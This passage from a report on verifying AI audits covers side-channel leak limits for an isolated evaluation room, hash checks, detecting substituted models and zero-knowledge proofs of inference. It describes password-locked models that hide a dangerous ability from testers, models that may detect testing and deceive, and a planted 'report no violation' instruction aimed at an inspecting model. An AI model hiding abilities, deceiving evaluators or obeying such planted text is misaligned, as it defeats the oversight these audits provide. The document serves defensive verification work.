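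Commenters raised several objections. Rounding errors can reveal what kind of processor is running the program, and it is hard to hide timing from a model that runs on many chips at once. Hardware faults could also let outside information in. The post's author replied that large computing clusters have between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours, while training GPT-3 took about 1 to 3 million device-hours. Even the highest of these figures gives an average of far less than one fault per training run:

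$$3{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{20}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.06$$

A random fault would also tell the program almost nothing useful about the outside world.

Cankaya's room needs repeatable calculations anyway, so that the clusters can compare results. It should therefore get much of this protection without extra measures when it replays a customer's request. An agent is harder to isolate this way because a realistic test may require a clock, tools and a simulated network. The post also limits its claim to specialised AI systems trained on carefully chosen data. A language model trained on web text may already have information about what AISI does, and 300 questions about dangerous pathogens would be a strong hint that someone was testing it.

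### Signals through walls, pipes and cables

Even with every unauthorised network cable removed, the hardware can still send signals through its surroundings. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), Cankaya's survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines how much data could escape this way. Cankaya carried it out because the taps in the audit design are useful only if nearly all the traffic passes through them. The survey assumes that the audited party owns the building and may have hidden transmitters inside the servers.

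The survey covers the following routes:

| Route | Data rates in published work or the survey's estimates | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300 kbit/s at very close range; 100 kbit/s through 15 cm of concrete | Metal enclosures, jammers, radio sensors |
| Sound in air | 800 kbit/s at 0.7 m; 180 kbit/s at 6 m | Metal sheets, bends in air ducts, inspections |
| Sound in solids | About 17 Mbit/s through 6 cm of steel | Air between racks, vibration-absorbing mounts |
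| Power cables | Several Mbit/s | Filters, added noise |
| Cooling water | 4 Mbit/s for sound across layers of steel and water; hundreds of kbit/s for electrical signals | A break where the water falls through air, electrical grounding |
| Hidden optical fibre | Probably Mbit/s | Inspections, new light signals at the boundary |
| People carrying devices | As much as a flash drive can hold | Guards, cameras, no unsupervised access |

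Many of these rates come from laboratory equipment designed to send data over short distances, so a hidden device in a crowded server rack would probably send data more slowly. The radio figures are more worrying because they came from ordinary computer memory. Cankaya would deal with radio and power cables first, since they can carry a lot of data without special hardware.

#### A limit that applies to any transmitter

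Shielding never blocks a signal completely, but a weak signal can carry only so much data. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the maximum:

$$C = B \log_2(1 + \text{SNR})$$

$C$ is the maximum data rate in bits per second. $B$ is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the frequency range the sender can use. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise at the receiver. A wider band lets the sender change the signal more often, and a higher ratio lets the receiver distinguish more levels at each change.

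For example, suppose a power cable's filter leaves a 10-kilohertz band open. If the signal is as strong as the noise, the cable can carry at most 10,000 bits per second. If the signal is 100 times stronger, the limit rises to about 66,600. The survey's example cluster has 64 such cables, which could together carry at most 0.64 megabits per second in the first case and about 4.3 in the second.

Engineers usually give the ratio in decibels (dB), where every drop of 10 dB makes the signal ten times weaker compared with the noise. To hold a 1-gigahertz band to 1 kilobit per second, the defender needs

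$$\text{SNR} = 2^{C/B} - 1 = 2^{0.000001} - 1 \approx 0.0000007 \approx -62 \text{ dB}$$

At this level, the noise is about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. The bound holds however good the attacker's equipment is, so it is useful when the attacker may be a state with unknown abilities. But the defender has to measure the signal and noise correctly, and the bound rises if the attacker can use a wider band.

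#### Weaker signals and louder noise

MIRI breaks the signal-to-noise ratio into three parts that a defender can change:

$$\text{SNR} \le \frac{P_{\text{hidden}} \times a}{P_{\text{jamming}}}$$

$P_{\text{hidden}}$ is the strongest signal the attacker can send without getting caught, $a$ is the fraction that gets through the shielding and filters, and $P_{\text{jamming}}$ is the noise the defender adds.

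Enclosures and filters reduce $a$. Some enclosures designed to a US National Security Agency standard weaken radio signals by 100 dB over a wide range of frequencies. AI servers are harder to enclose that well because they need heavy power cables, cooling and a lot of airflow. The survey therefore proposes a cheaper sheet-metal enclosure around each *pod*, a group of eight racks, and relies on other defences to make up the difference.

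Jammers add noise that has to be unpredictable, or the attacker could subtract it from the received signal. The metal enclosure keeps the noise from disturbing equipment outside, which may also help the operator comply with laws against jamming.

Sensors and inspections reduce $P_{\text{hidden}}$, because a strong signal or an unexplained transmitter could expose the attacker. A jammer would normally drown out the defender's sensors too, but the defender can briefly turn the jammer off at unpredictable moments to listen, or leave it on and subtract its signal, which the defender knows. Ordinary radio equipment has reduced its own interference by 39 dB this way.

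The effects add up in decibels. Suppose that, without any defences, a hidden transmitter's signal would reach a receiver 20 dB above the noise. An enclosure might weaken the signal by 40 dB, jamming might raise the noise by 30 dB, and sensors might force the attacker to transmit 12 dB more quietly:

$$20 - 40 - 30 - 12 = -62 \text{ dB}$$

No defence has to be perfect, but each needs protection from tampering. If someone disabled the enclosure in this example, the limit for a 1-gigahertz band would rise from about 1 kilobit per second to about 9 megabits per second.

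### Why the evaluation room needs stricter protection

The survey tolerates a leak of a few kilobits per second from a data centre. How much protection that gives depends heavily on the size of the secret:

| Secret | Size | Time at 5 kbit/s | Time at 1 bit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 70 billion weights, at 8 bits each | 560 billion bits | About 3.5 years | About 17,700 years |
| Ten-kilobyte report | 80,000 bits | 16 seconds | About 22 hours |
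| Encryption key | 256 bits | 0.05 seconds | About 4 minutes |

A limit of 5 kilobits per second would make stealing the model very slow, but it wouldn't stop the audited party from smuggling out written results. At 16 bits per token, that rate could carry about 300 tokens a second, or 27 million a day. MIRI considers such rates useless for training that must keep several groups of machines in step, and "borderline useless" for secretly running a model across several groups. But a hidden model that fits inside one pod could still send out its answers as text. The auditor would need other checks to find it, such as the memory tests described earlier.

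The 3.5-year figure also assumes a single leak. A data centre with 200,000 chips would have about 350 pods of 576 chips each. If every pod leaked a different part of the model at 5 kilobits per second, and the building's outer defences stopped none of it, the whole model could escape in less than four days. That many hidden transmitters would be much easier for inspectors to find, but the parties should still set a limit for the whole site as well as for each pod.

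The isolated evaluation room needs a much lower limit because even a few bits could matter if they reached the auditor. Holding the same 1-gigahertz band to ten bits an hour would require a signal-to-noise ratio of about −117 dB, with a signal about 300,000 times weaker than at −62 dB.

The room also has to block slow routes, such as magnetism and heat, that are safe to ignore in a data centre. Researchers have sent 40 bits per second magnetically through a metal cage designed to block radio signals. At that rate, stealing a 70-billion-weight model would take more than 400 years, but stealing a 256-bit key would take about six seconds.

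The audited party should supply and control the jammers in the evaluation room, as long as they don't interfere with the auditor's machines. If the auditor supplied them, their random-looking noise could contain encrypted secrets. This differs from the data centre, where the auditor supplies the jammers because the audited party is the suspect.

With only about three racks to protect, the parties could afford an enclosure that meets government standards for rooms holding secrets, though Cankaya considers such enclosures unsuitable for rapid use across whole data centres. The parties could also put the room far from the building's outer walls, switch the equipment on only for checks and wipe it afterwards. Guarding the room closely would also help against the physical attacks on enclave memory described earlier.

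### Can the defence win for less than 1 percent of the cost?

MIRI expects that the defender of a guarded data centre can have the advantage over an attacker who has to stay hidden. It estimates that materials cost $35,000 to $150,000 per pod, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the hardware's value at $4 million per rack.

These conclusions come from three weeks of research into published work, with no hardware tests. According to the survey, the parties would probably want to build a prototype and attack it before trusting the design. The survey also invites experts to challenge its claim that the list of possible routes is complete, since a missing route could bypass every other defence.

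The Shannon–Hartley bound is the most reliable part of the argument. The cost estimate is much less certain, mainly because of the power filters. Manufacturers mostly make them by hand to order, so Cankaya had to guess what mass production would cost. The filters also don't block low frequencies. The survey proposes extra equipment to add noise at those frequencies, which would limit each cable to tens of bits per second. At 20 bits per second each, 64 cables would still carry 1,280 bits per second, a large share of a limit of only a few kilobits.

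The estimate also leaves out guards and inspections. Inspectors can look at the equipment, open servers or X-ray parts, but they might have to take hardware apart completely to find a carefully hidden transmitter. Destroying ten racks this way would cost about $40 million. If 1 percent of racks contained a transmitter, ten randomly chosen racks would have only about a 10 percent chance of including one.

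A site with 350 pods contains about $11 billion worth of racks, so one such inspection would cost about 0.4 percent of their value. At a site with ten pods, it would cost more than 12 percent. The claim that inspection costs less than 1 percent is therefore plausible for materials, but the full cost could stay that low only at very large sites that rarely destroyed racks. Inspectors could save money by dismantling only the parts most likely to hide a transmitter.

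Cheap tests could reduce some of the uncertainty. Cankaya says that electrical engineers could use ordinary electronics to test the combination of jamming and listening. One team could then build a full enclosure around a pod while another hides transmitters in the servers and tries to get data out.

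## How do the parties settle doubts about inputs and results?

Even if the room works as designed and no secrets leak, the institute in the biology case has only a number, 212 out of 300, which is only as good as the model, data and test that went in. Each side also has to rely on something the other side supplied.

### Is this the model that customers use?

The best available check is to hash the weights and code during the evaluation, hash them again on the servers that customers use, and compare. Scher and Thiergart suggest also tracing the model to its origin by re-running parts of its training and checking that the last stage produces weights with the same hash. Hashing the code matters because a developer could add a filter that blocks biology questions during the test and remove it afterwards. One of Cankaya's example rules would make developers commit to a model's *scaffolding*, the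 surrounding software that gives it tools and instructions.

Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between the outside evaluation and the release. The hashes then won't match even if the developer is honest, and this check can't distinguish a small correction from a new model.

Scher and Thiergart suggest an *audit trail*, a secure record of every version of the model and how it differs from the one before. It could show that the released model is the tested one with a few changes, and an agreement could limit how much a developer may change before release. But a small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour, so it would be safer to repeat a short version of the test after any change.

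An auditor can also check how the developer made a change. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which a company that fine-tunes a model records and hashes the numbers that pass between blocks of its layers. The customer later picks a block, recomputes it in an enclave and compares the results. The same method can check the finished model's replies, since a swapped model should cause a mismatch. Each check covers only part of the computation, so the company must not be able to predict which block the customer will pick.

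#### Testing from outside

If the developer won't allow hashing on its public servers, the auditor can compare replies instead to check whether those servers run the same model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights.

A deviation doesn't prove dishonesty. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that an honest service may run the right model with different settings from the auditor's, so an auditor who compares it with just one setup can mistake a legitimate choice for a substitution. A dishonest service could use a cheaper model for only a small share of requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that it could also recognise the auditor's unusual prompts and send only those to the real model.

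*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of replies an auditor needs:

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of requests that go to the substitute, $q$ is the chance that one of its replies reveals the substitution, and $\delta$ is the highest chance of missing the substitution that the auditor will accept. If the service swaps the model for 5 percent of requests and a fifth of those replies reveal it, the auditor needs about 300 replies for a 95 percent chance of noticing. If it swaps the model for 1 percent, the auditor needs about 1,500. A real audit would need more, because the formula assumes that replies from the original model never look suspicious.

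Tests of whether customers are getting the audited model usually require a copy of that model for comparison. When the weights are secret, the isolated environment could hold the copy. The auditor would collect replies through ordinary paid accounts and send them into the environment, where computers would calculate how likely the audited weights were to produce them. The developer couldn't give the auditor's requests special treatment as long as they looked like other customers' requests.

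*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) argues that a substitute similar enough to pass the tests usually gives up part of the saving that made cheating attractive. This is reassuring about a company that wants to cut its computing bill, but not about a state that wants to hide a dangerous ability and doesn't care what it costs.

#### A decoy with the right hash

A developer could also hide an ability inside the model it submits. Harack and colleagues describe a model trained to show a dangerous ability only when given a secret password. The developer submits this model for testing and then deploys the same file, so every hash matches. Fine-tuning might not reveal the ability either, because the locked model may show no sign of it that training could strengthen.

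Harack and colleagues suggest training small models with the developer's algorithm on data known to be clean. If these experiments predict a much more capable model than the one the developer submitted, the developer may be hiding something. They aren't sure that even skilled inspectors with full access would catch the trick without the time and computing power for such experiments. A continuous audit could also catch the trick, because the taps would record the password along with the rest of the request. If the auditor's random sample included that request, the environment would replay it with the ability unlocked.

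### Did the audited party choose or alter its evidence?

A commitment shows that a file hasn't changed since a certain date. The file could have been misleading from the start.

Suppose a developer claims to have trained a model on harmless data, and the environment re-runs part of the training to check. The developer could hide the finished weights of a different model in the data and write code that unpacks them. The re-run would then appear to produce the declared model without doing any real training.

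To prevent this, Baker and colleagues would restrict what the code can do. Training normally repeats a few standard steps: the model makes a prediction, the software measures the error, and a simple rule adjusts the weights to reduce it. The auditor could require the code to follow this structure and replace the step that calculates the adjustments with a version it knows to be correct. The developer could then no longer copy the hidden weights straight into the model.

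They also suggest several ways to check the data:

- The auditor can compare the frequency of words or other patterns with what is normal for that kind of data.
- The developer can show where a random sample came from, such as its position in a public dataset or the program that generated it.
- An existing model can try to predict the data, since unusually poor predictions may mean that it isn't what the developer claims.
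- An AI inspector can look for anything that seems out of place.

These checks make fraud harder but can't rule it out. Someone could plant a message in a public dataset years before a developer uses it. The auditor could accept only old datasets, but the resulting models would probably be worse. Legitimate data can also look strange, especially when it is in a less common language or comes from another AI model.

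Showing that the developer supplied everything is harder. The environment could collect records directly from the data centre's systems instead of accepting files the developer selected, but secrets could then leak through that connection too. Cankaya's taps are a compromise, because they record the traffic as it happens and send out only hashes.

### Is there other work that the room can't see?

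The room can check only the work that the audited party declares or the taps record. To look for other work in a known data centre, an auditor can use compute accounting, which checks whether any chip-hours are left over. Baker and colleagues use this calculation:

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per chip-hour} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, so the result depends heavily on the auditor's estimate of it.

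An auditor who overestimates utilisation might suspect a large hidden job when the operator's software is simply inefficient. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose each chip can do $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations an hour, and the operator declares a training run of $10^{25}$ operations. At 50 percent utilisation, the run would use about 5.6 million chip-hours, leaving 1.6 million unexplained. At 40 percent, it would use about 6.9 million, leaving fewer than 0.3 million.

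Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor assume high utilisation, which leaves less room to hide work but causes more false alarms. The auditor could reduce those alarms by helping honest operators make their software more efficient. It could also measure the chips' power draw over time and compare it with the pattern expected from the declared job. A dishonest operator might still finish the job in fewer hours while imitating that pattern.

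None of these methods would find a secret data centre. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory would be more reliable than searching for hidden buildings, because few companies make the chips and developers may be able to spread a training run across many small sites. The auditor would then look for missing chips. Chips made or sold before tracking began would still be a problem.

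### Could text in the records fool the inspecting model?

When an AI model screens the contract request for fraud, whoever wrote the request might have included an instruction to ignore the rest and report no violation. This is *prompt injection*, and an attacker can test it in private on any model with public weights.

Models with secret weights would prevent that, but both parties would have to trust whoever built them. The majority vote suggested earlier against sabotaged models could spread that trust. Suppose auditing firms in five countries each supply a model, and a verdict needs at least three votes. If a planted instruction has a 10 percent chance of fooling each model, and the chances are independent, it fools three or more only about 0.9 percent of the time:

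$$\binom{5}{3}(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

The models probably won't be that independent, because developers train them in similar ways on similar text. If one planted instruction in 50 works on every model, voting can't reduce the risk below 2 percent.

Screening old records again with newer models helps here too, because the hashes fix the contract's wording on the day it passes the tap.

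Finding planted text doesn't show who put it there. A customer planning a fraud has a reason to mislead the inspecting model even if the data centre's owner is honest.

### Does a closed-room result hold outside?

The biology questions have fixed answers, so a model that answers them correctly inside the room will probably do so outside. But a real user could also give the model a search engine and laboratory software, and ask follow-up questions for weeks. The score of 212 therefore measures the model's performance without that help, and the model could do better with it.

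Harack and colleagues also argue that any such test result should count as a lower limit on what a model can do, because users often discover a model's abilities gradually in the months after its release. A result can therefore prove that a model has exceeded an agreed level of ability, but not that it is below that level.

Tests of behaviour are even less reliable. A model that doesn't deceive anyone in a closed room might do so when it has real tools and something to gain, and it might detect that it is being tested. Scher and Thiergart say that current evaluations cannot measure what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. They also note that some risks come from a model's interactions with the world, which evaluators can't easily reproduce in advance.

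Instead of building and reviewing a simulated internet, the parties could take the tests that don't need secret questions, repeat them on the released product with its normal tools, and publish the difference in scores. If the scores differ widely, the auditor should also put less weight on the closed-room result for the secret questions. Auditors also need to keep monitoring the model after release, since it may do things that no test anticipated.

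### What if the auditor's test is a way to spy?

The audited party also has doubts, because a single permitted answer can reveal a military secret, and the test that produces it may look harmless. In an example from Harack and colleagues, an auditor tests whether a state's model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and the result could reveal a weakness in that state's military.

If the audited party can always refuse a test, it can protect its secrets. But to decide whether to refuse, it has to see enough of the test to learn what the auditor suspects. Refusing also gives the auditor information. For example, if a state accepts 40 image tests but refuses the one about camouflage, the auditor learns to look more closely at camouflage.

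A third party could review the tests instead. Harack and colleagues suggest using assessors from neutral states, or software that checks each secret test against its declared purpose. For example, the software could replace some of the institute's questions with public questions about the same branch of biology. If the model's results changed sharply, the secret questions might be measuring something else. The secret questions might also be harder, so the reviewers would have to match the two sets for difficulty.

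The reviewing software could be dishonest too, and checking it would take another program that someone has to trust. Harack and colleagues don't claim to solve this problem. More practically, they propose that the auditor commit to a test before finding out which checks the test will face. An auditor with a dishonest test then risks exposure, while an audited party that refuses a test after it has passed all the checks has to explain its refusal to other states.

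### Who is to blame when a check fails?

A failed hash check doesn't show whether the cause was fraud, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya calls this the *attribution problem*. A cheat can use technical excuses if the auditor accepts them too easily, but the agreement will soon collapse if the auditor treats every fault as cheating. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning about acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

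The mismatch looks the same whether a disk corrupted one character of the contract or someone replaced the whole document, so the parties can't tell the cause from the mismatch alone. To help narrow it down, the audited party could keep a second copy of each record on separate equipment, and the environment could repeat a failed check on other machines. If the repeat succeeds, the fault was probably in the first check. If the record still doesn't match, the parties have ruled out only some of the innocent explanations.

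#### Agreeing on a normal number of faults

Cankaya wants the parties to test the system before using it, to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. The parties could then use the results to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

Suppose those tests show that honest equipment fails one check in 100,000. At 11,000 checks a day, the parties should expect about 3.3 faults a month. If they investigate only when there are nine or more in a month, random faults will trigger an investigation about once in 12 years.

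That tolerance would also make cheating harder to detect. In the 200,000-chip data centre described earlier, about 155,000 forbidden requests a day would add an average of three failed checks a month. If every failure led to an investigation, the parties would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one forbidden request in a month. With the threshold of nine, the chance of an investigation in any month falls to about 18 percent. The parties should therefore use the monthly total only to decide when to start a major investigation, and still record and repeat every failed check.

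The agreed number should also come from tests that the audited party doesn't control. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* shows that reputation can't deter a company that can reduce its risk of detection by cheating more. An agreement could create this problem by basing each year's normal fault rate on the previous year's, because a patient cheat could slowly raise the rate.

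#### Investigating in steps

Baker and colleagues list several responses to unclear evidence, from mild to severe:

| Response | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | A permanent commission of experts asks for an explanation | A cheat can invent one |
| Focused investigation | The auditor checks the suspicious site or records much more heavily | Costs time and money |
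| More intrusive checks | Tests release more information, and more people may read the records | Can expose secrets |
| Precautionary pause | The audited party switches off some or all of its AI computers | Can be very expensive |
| Partial penalty | Other states impose part of the punishment, or impose it with some probability | May punish an honest party |

Nuclear inspectors already work this way. When a finding is unclear, the International Atomic Energy Agency sometimes has a facility's entire stock of nuclear material measured again. The expense gives operators a reason to keep careful records.

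At first, the audited party's own employees, who may already have access to the records, could read them. Letting the auditor's staff read the code would be a last resort. Releasing even a few more kilobytes could reveal an algorithm, so the parties should agree on each step before a dispute begins. Otherwise, an auditor could use a minor fault as an excuse to demand secrets.

Cankaya wants the procedure to end with a firm finding of either technical error or malice, but that may not always be possible. Baker and colleagues include partial penalties because a cheat might otherwise split a major violation into a series of small, ambiguous ones.

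#### Appeals inside the room

Disputes over an AI inspector's judgement need a different procedure, because the machines may all have worked correctly. For the auditor-in-a-box, the prototype with signed plans, the proposed procedure is an appeal inside the environment. If the inspecting model flags the contract as part of a fraud, the data centre's owner has a fixed time to submit more context, such as earlier messages showing that a law firm was preparing a training exercise. The model considers this evidence under instructions that both sides have signed, so neither can use the appeal to extract data or widen the investigation.

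A dishonest party could keep submitting slightly different excuses until one was accepted. To discourage this, the environment would record every appeal and its outcome in a public ledger that nobody can edit. Many rejected appeals would be a sign of dishonesty, since an honest party would need only an occasional correction.

The designers argue that this process can settle almost any dispute because a wrongly accused party will have evidence to clear itself. That seems too optimistic, since a company may not know why a customer wrote a strange prompt, and a flipped bit may leave no evidence.

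The ledger could also leak information, because each successful appeal adds a summary of a few words, written by an AI model. Five words chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry about 66 bits, compared with one bit for a pass or fail. The environment could limit this to 4 bits by replacing the summary with one of 16 standard reasons.

### When does cheating stop paying?

The parties will never remove every doubt, so they also need to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile. Cankaya's idea of a covert adversary comes from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) sought a middle ground between methods that assume everyone follows the rules and less efficient methods that withstand any attack.

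A fairly small chance of detection can be enough to deter a covert adversary. Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen (2009), in *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost*, showed how to catch cheating a quarter of the time while roughly doubling the resources a protocol needs. Their method requires most participants to be honest, which two rival states can't guarantee by themselves.

The necessary penalty depends on whether a cheat keeps the gain after being found out. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a paper about supply chains, gives both cases. Let $g$ be the gain, $p$ the chance of detection and $S$ the penalty. If the cheat loses the gain, honesty pays better when

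$$S > \frac{1-p}{p}\,g$$

If the cheat keeps it, the condition is Cankaya's deterrence rule, rearranged to give the penalty:

$$S > \frac{g}{p}$$

The second case fits AI better, because nobody can take back what a state learned from a forbidden experiment. If the experiment is worth 2 billion dollars and the audit has a 25 percent chance of detecting it, the penalty must exceed 8 billion dollars to deter the state.

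That assumes detection always leads to punishment. If the cheat can blame a technical fault and there is only a 40 percent chance, $c$, that other states will reject the excuse and impose the penalty, the threshold becomes (in billions of dollars)

$$S > \frac{g}{p \times c} = \frac{2}{0.25 \times 0.4} = 20$$

Now suppose the largest penalty other states would realistically impose is 5 billion dollars. Even an audit that detected every violation would give an expected penalty of only 2 billion, the same as the gain. More checks couldn't fix this, so the parties would have to get better at proving who was to blame or agree on heavier penalties in advance.

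Evidence that outsiders can verify would help, because other states may have to impose the sanctions. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) describes earlier work by Asharov and Orlandi on protocols that produce a certificate of cheating that third parties can check. For an AI audit, the certificate would have to prove the violation without revealing the records behind it.

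These formulas treat cheating as a single gamble by someone who cares only about the average outcome. A government that is cautious or would lose future cooperation might need less deterrence. A government that thinks its survival is at stake might accept almost any risk.

The value of cheating can also change over time. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) shows that penalties deter a group of colluding insiders only if the expected penalty is at least as large as the value of the leak at all times. Suppose the expected penalty for stealing a model's weights is always $2 billion, but the weights are worth $1 billion to the thief for most of the year and $5 billion in the week before release. The thief can follow the rules for months and then steal the weights that week.

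Repeated checks work well against a continuing violation, so the parties can rely partly on penalties to discourage long-term cheating. The room has to prevent theft of the weights, however, because an auditor has to smuggle them out only once, and a rival might consider a leading model worth any punishment.

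## Could a mathematical proof or a trusted inspector do the job instead?

The surest way to prevent an auditor's machines from being used to smuggle out a model's weights is to keep the weights off those machines. A zero-knowledge proof would do this with mathematics, where the warhead researchers used neutrons. The audited party runs the computation on its own machines and sends the auditor a file showing that it did so correctly, without revealing the private inputs. Cankaya considers this a "plan B" that could replace the air-gapped room if such proofs become practical.

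The audited party proves that it knows a secret $w$ for which

$$C(x, w) = y$$

Here $C$ is a computation both sides know, $x$ is what the auditor already has, and $y$ is the claimed result. For the customer's contract request, $x$ would be the hashes from the network tap and the hash of the approved model. The secret $w$ would be the contract, the reply and the weights, and $y$ would be "these match".

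### How a proof can be convincing without showing anything

Recent systems work roughly like this:

1. The audited party commits to the model's weights.
2. It runs the model and records the intermediate numbers.
3. Its software turns the record into polynomials (formulas such as $x^2 + 3x$), arranged so that two of them are identical if every step was right and different if any step was wrong.
4. The software compares the two at a random value of $x$.
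5. It mixes random numbers into the record, so the values it reveals for the comparison give away nothing about the secrets.

The comparison works because different polynomials rarely agree. For example, $x^2$ and $3x$ are equal only when $x$ is 0 or 3. If $x$ is a random choice from a million values, a cheat who passes off one as the other has at most a 2 in a million chance of success. More generally, for polynomials whose highest power is $d$ and a choice of $N$ values,

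$$P(\text{cheat passes}) \le \frac{d}{N}$$

Real systems use an enormous $N$. They usually derive the random value by hashing everything the audited party has already committed to, so the party can't choose a value that suits it.

The auditor checks the proof on its own computer, so it doesn't have to trust the audited party's hardware or bring its own equipment into the data centre's secure area. The taps would still be necessary, because a proof about one request doesn't cover work the audited party never declared.

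A proof also protects only the developer's secrets. In the biology case, the developer would have to run its model on the institute's 300 questions to produce the proof, so it would see them. A zero-knowledge proof therefore can't be a complete solution for secret tests, however efficient it becomes.

### From an hour to seconds

Early proofs were slow. According to Cankaya, ZKML took about an hour on 128 processor cores, with a terabyte of memory, to prove one run of a model with 81 million weights. In 2024, zkLLM moved the work to a GPU and proved a pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-weight Llama model in 803 seconds.

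Some estimates make these proofs seem even slower than they are. Karvonen and colleagues cite an extrapolation that zkLLM would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply, plus 23 days to commit to the model, but this assumes a separate proof and a new commitment for every token. An auditor checking a finished reply needs only one pass over the whole text, and one commitment is enough because the weights don't change between tokens.

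Other systems aimed to cover a wider range of models. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports proofs for every model in a standard set of AI benchmarks for small devices, but Karvonen and colleagues say it takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a language model with 7 billion weights.

Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proved a 32-billion-weight model's computation on a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds.

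| System | Model | Hardware | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | 81 million weights | 128 processor cores | About an hour for one run |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion weights | One A100 | 803 s for 2,048 tokens |
| ZKTorch, 2025 | 7 billion weights | Not stated | About 2,646 s per token |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion weights | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion weights, 17 billion per token | One H100 | About 9 s per 1,024-token request, in batches |

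The last figure is an average over batches of 24 requests. A single FlashProve proof takes 58.8 seconds, according to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different checking method that happens to share the model's name. Proving time also depends heavily on hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving just 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small took about 104 seconds on 32 processor threads.

Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one. A FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes, and a single thread on an ordinary processor can check it in about 21 seconds. The developer commits to the weights once, which takes about 39 minutes, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

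Proofs can be even faster if the developer gives up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens a few randomly chosen paths through the model. Each proof includes the weights along those paths, so the method suits a developer who can accept showing an auditor small pieces of the model.

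### What could 100 GPUs prove in a day?

The 11,000 daily checks used earlier in this account of sampling come from an estimate by Cankaya based on zkLLM. At 803 seconds per proof, one GPU can produce

$$\frac{86{,}400}{803} \approx 108$$

proofs a day, so 100 GPUs can produce about 11,000. If all of them pass, that is enough for the 0.028 percent limit on violations worked out earlier. Those 100 GPUs are 0.05 percent of the example data centre's 200,000 chips.

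Cankaya expects a model 100 times larger to need only ten times as much proving time, because zkLLM's proving time grew with roughly the square root of model size. The same audit would then need 1,000 GPUs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper about proofs of training, found a similar pattern, with proving time rising 8.3 times when the model became 104 times larger. But neither result covers models with more than 13 billion weights. In the *zkLLMPoT* tests on models of one to two billion weights, one step of the attention calculation took more than half the time, and the time for that step doesn't grow in proportion to the number of weights. The parts that do should eventually take up most of the time, so Cankaya's figure for very large models may be too low.

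The newer systems more than make up for this. At Sable's speed, about 12 GPUs could produce 11,000 proofs a day, for a larger model and longer requests. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and this audit would produce that many in less than two days. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

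FlashProve hides the weights, and at 110 tokens per second two H100s could cover 11,000 requests a day. But it accepts at most 1,024 tokens at a time, while the requests in Cankaya's example for the evaluation room average about 6,000. It also checks only one generated token per request by default. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token made no measurable difference to the speed, although this option allows some deviation from the model's top choice.

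Proving every request is still impractical. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times the GPU time that ordinary software needs to process the same text. At that rate, proving one request in 7,200 would add about 1 percent to total GPU time. Random sampling in a large data centre needs far fewer proofs than that, so GPU time is no longer the main obstacle.

### Obstacles that faster chips won't remove

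#### The proof covers a slightly different model

Proofs work with whole numbers, but AI chips round as they calculate. FlashProve and Sable therefore convert the model into an integer version and prove what that version would output.

The two versions often give different results. Solberg found that the integer version of the 32-billion-weight model ranked a different next token first at about one position in seven. Ticong reports that when Anthropic's team compared 192 ordinary replies with the integer version of Llama 4, none matched its top-ranked token at every position. If an auditor demanded exact proofs of traffic from a normal data centre, honest operators would constantly fail.

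The operator could serve the integer version to customers instead. Solberg tested this on two other models and found that scores fell by at most 1.7 points on two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. That loss might be acceptable under a treaty, but a company with impatient customers would probably object to changing its product for the auditor.

Another possibility is to run Cankaya's emulator inside the proof to reproduce the chip's rounding, but Cankaya calls this an open and intricate problem.

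In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes leaving the served model unchanged and proving that randomly chosen blocks of its calculation are within normal rounding error. This gives a weaker guarantee. With the default settings, an operator could skip almost half the computation, or replace almost half the tokens in every reply, without being likely to fail. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes about 2,070 samples per proof instead of 315. Song's main timing, 450 seconds, is for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

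#### Some secrets still show

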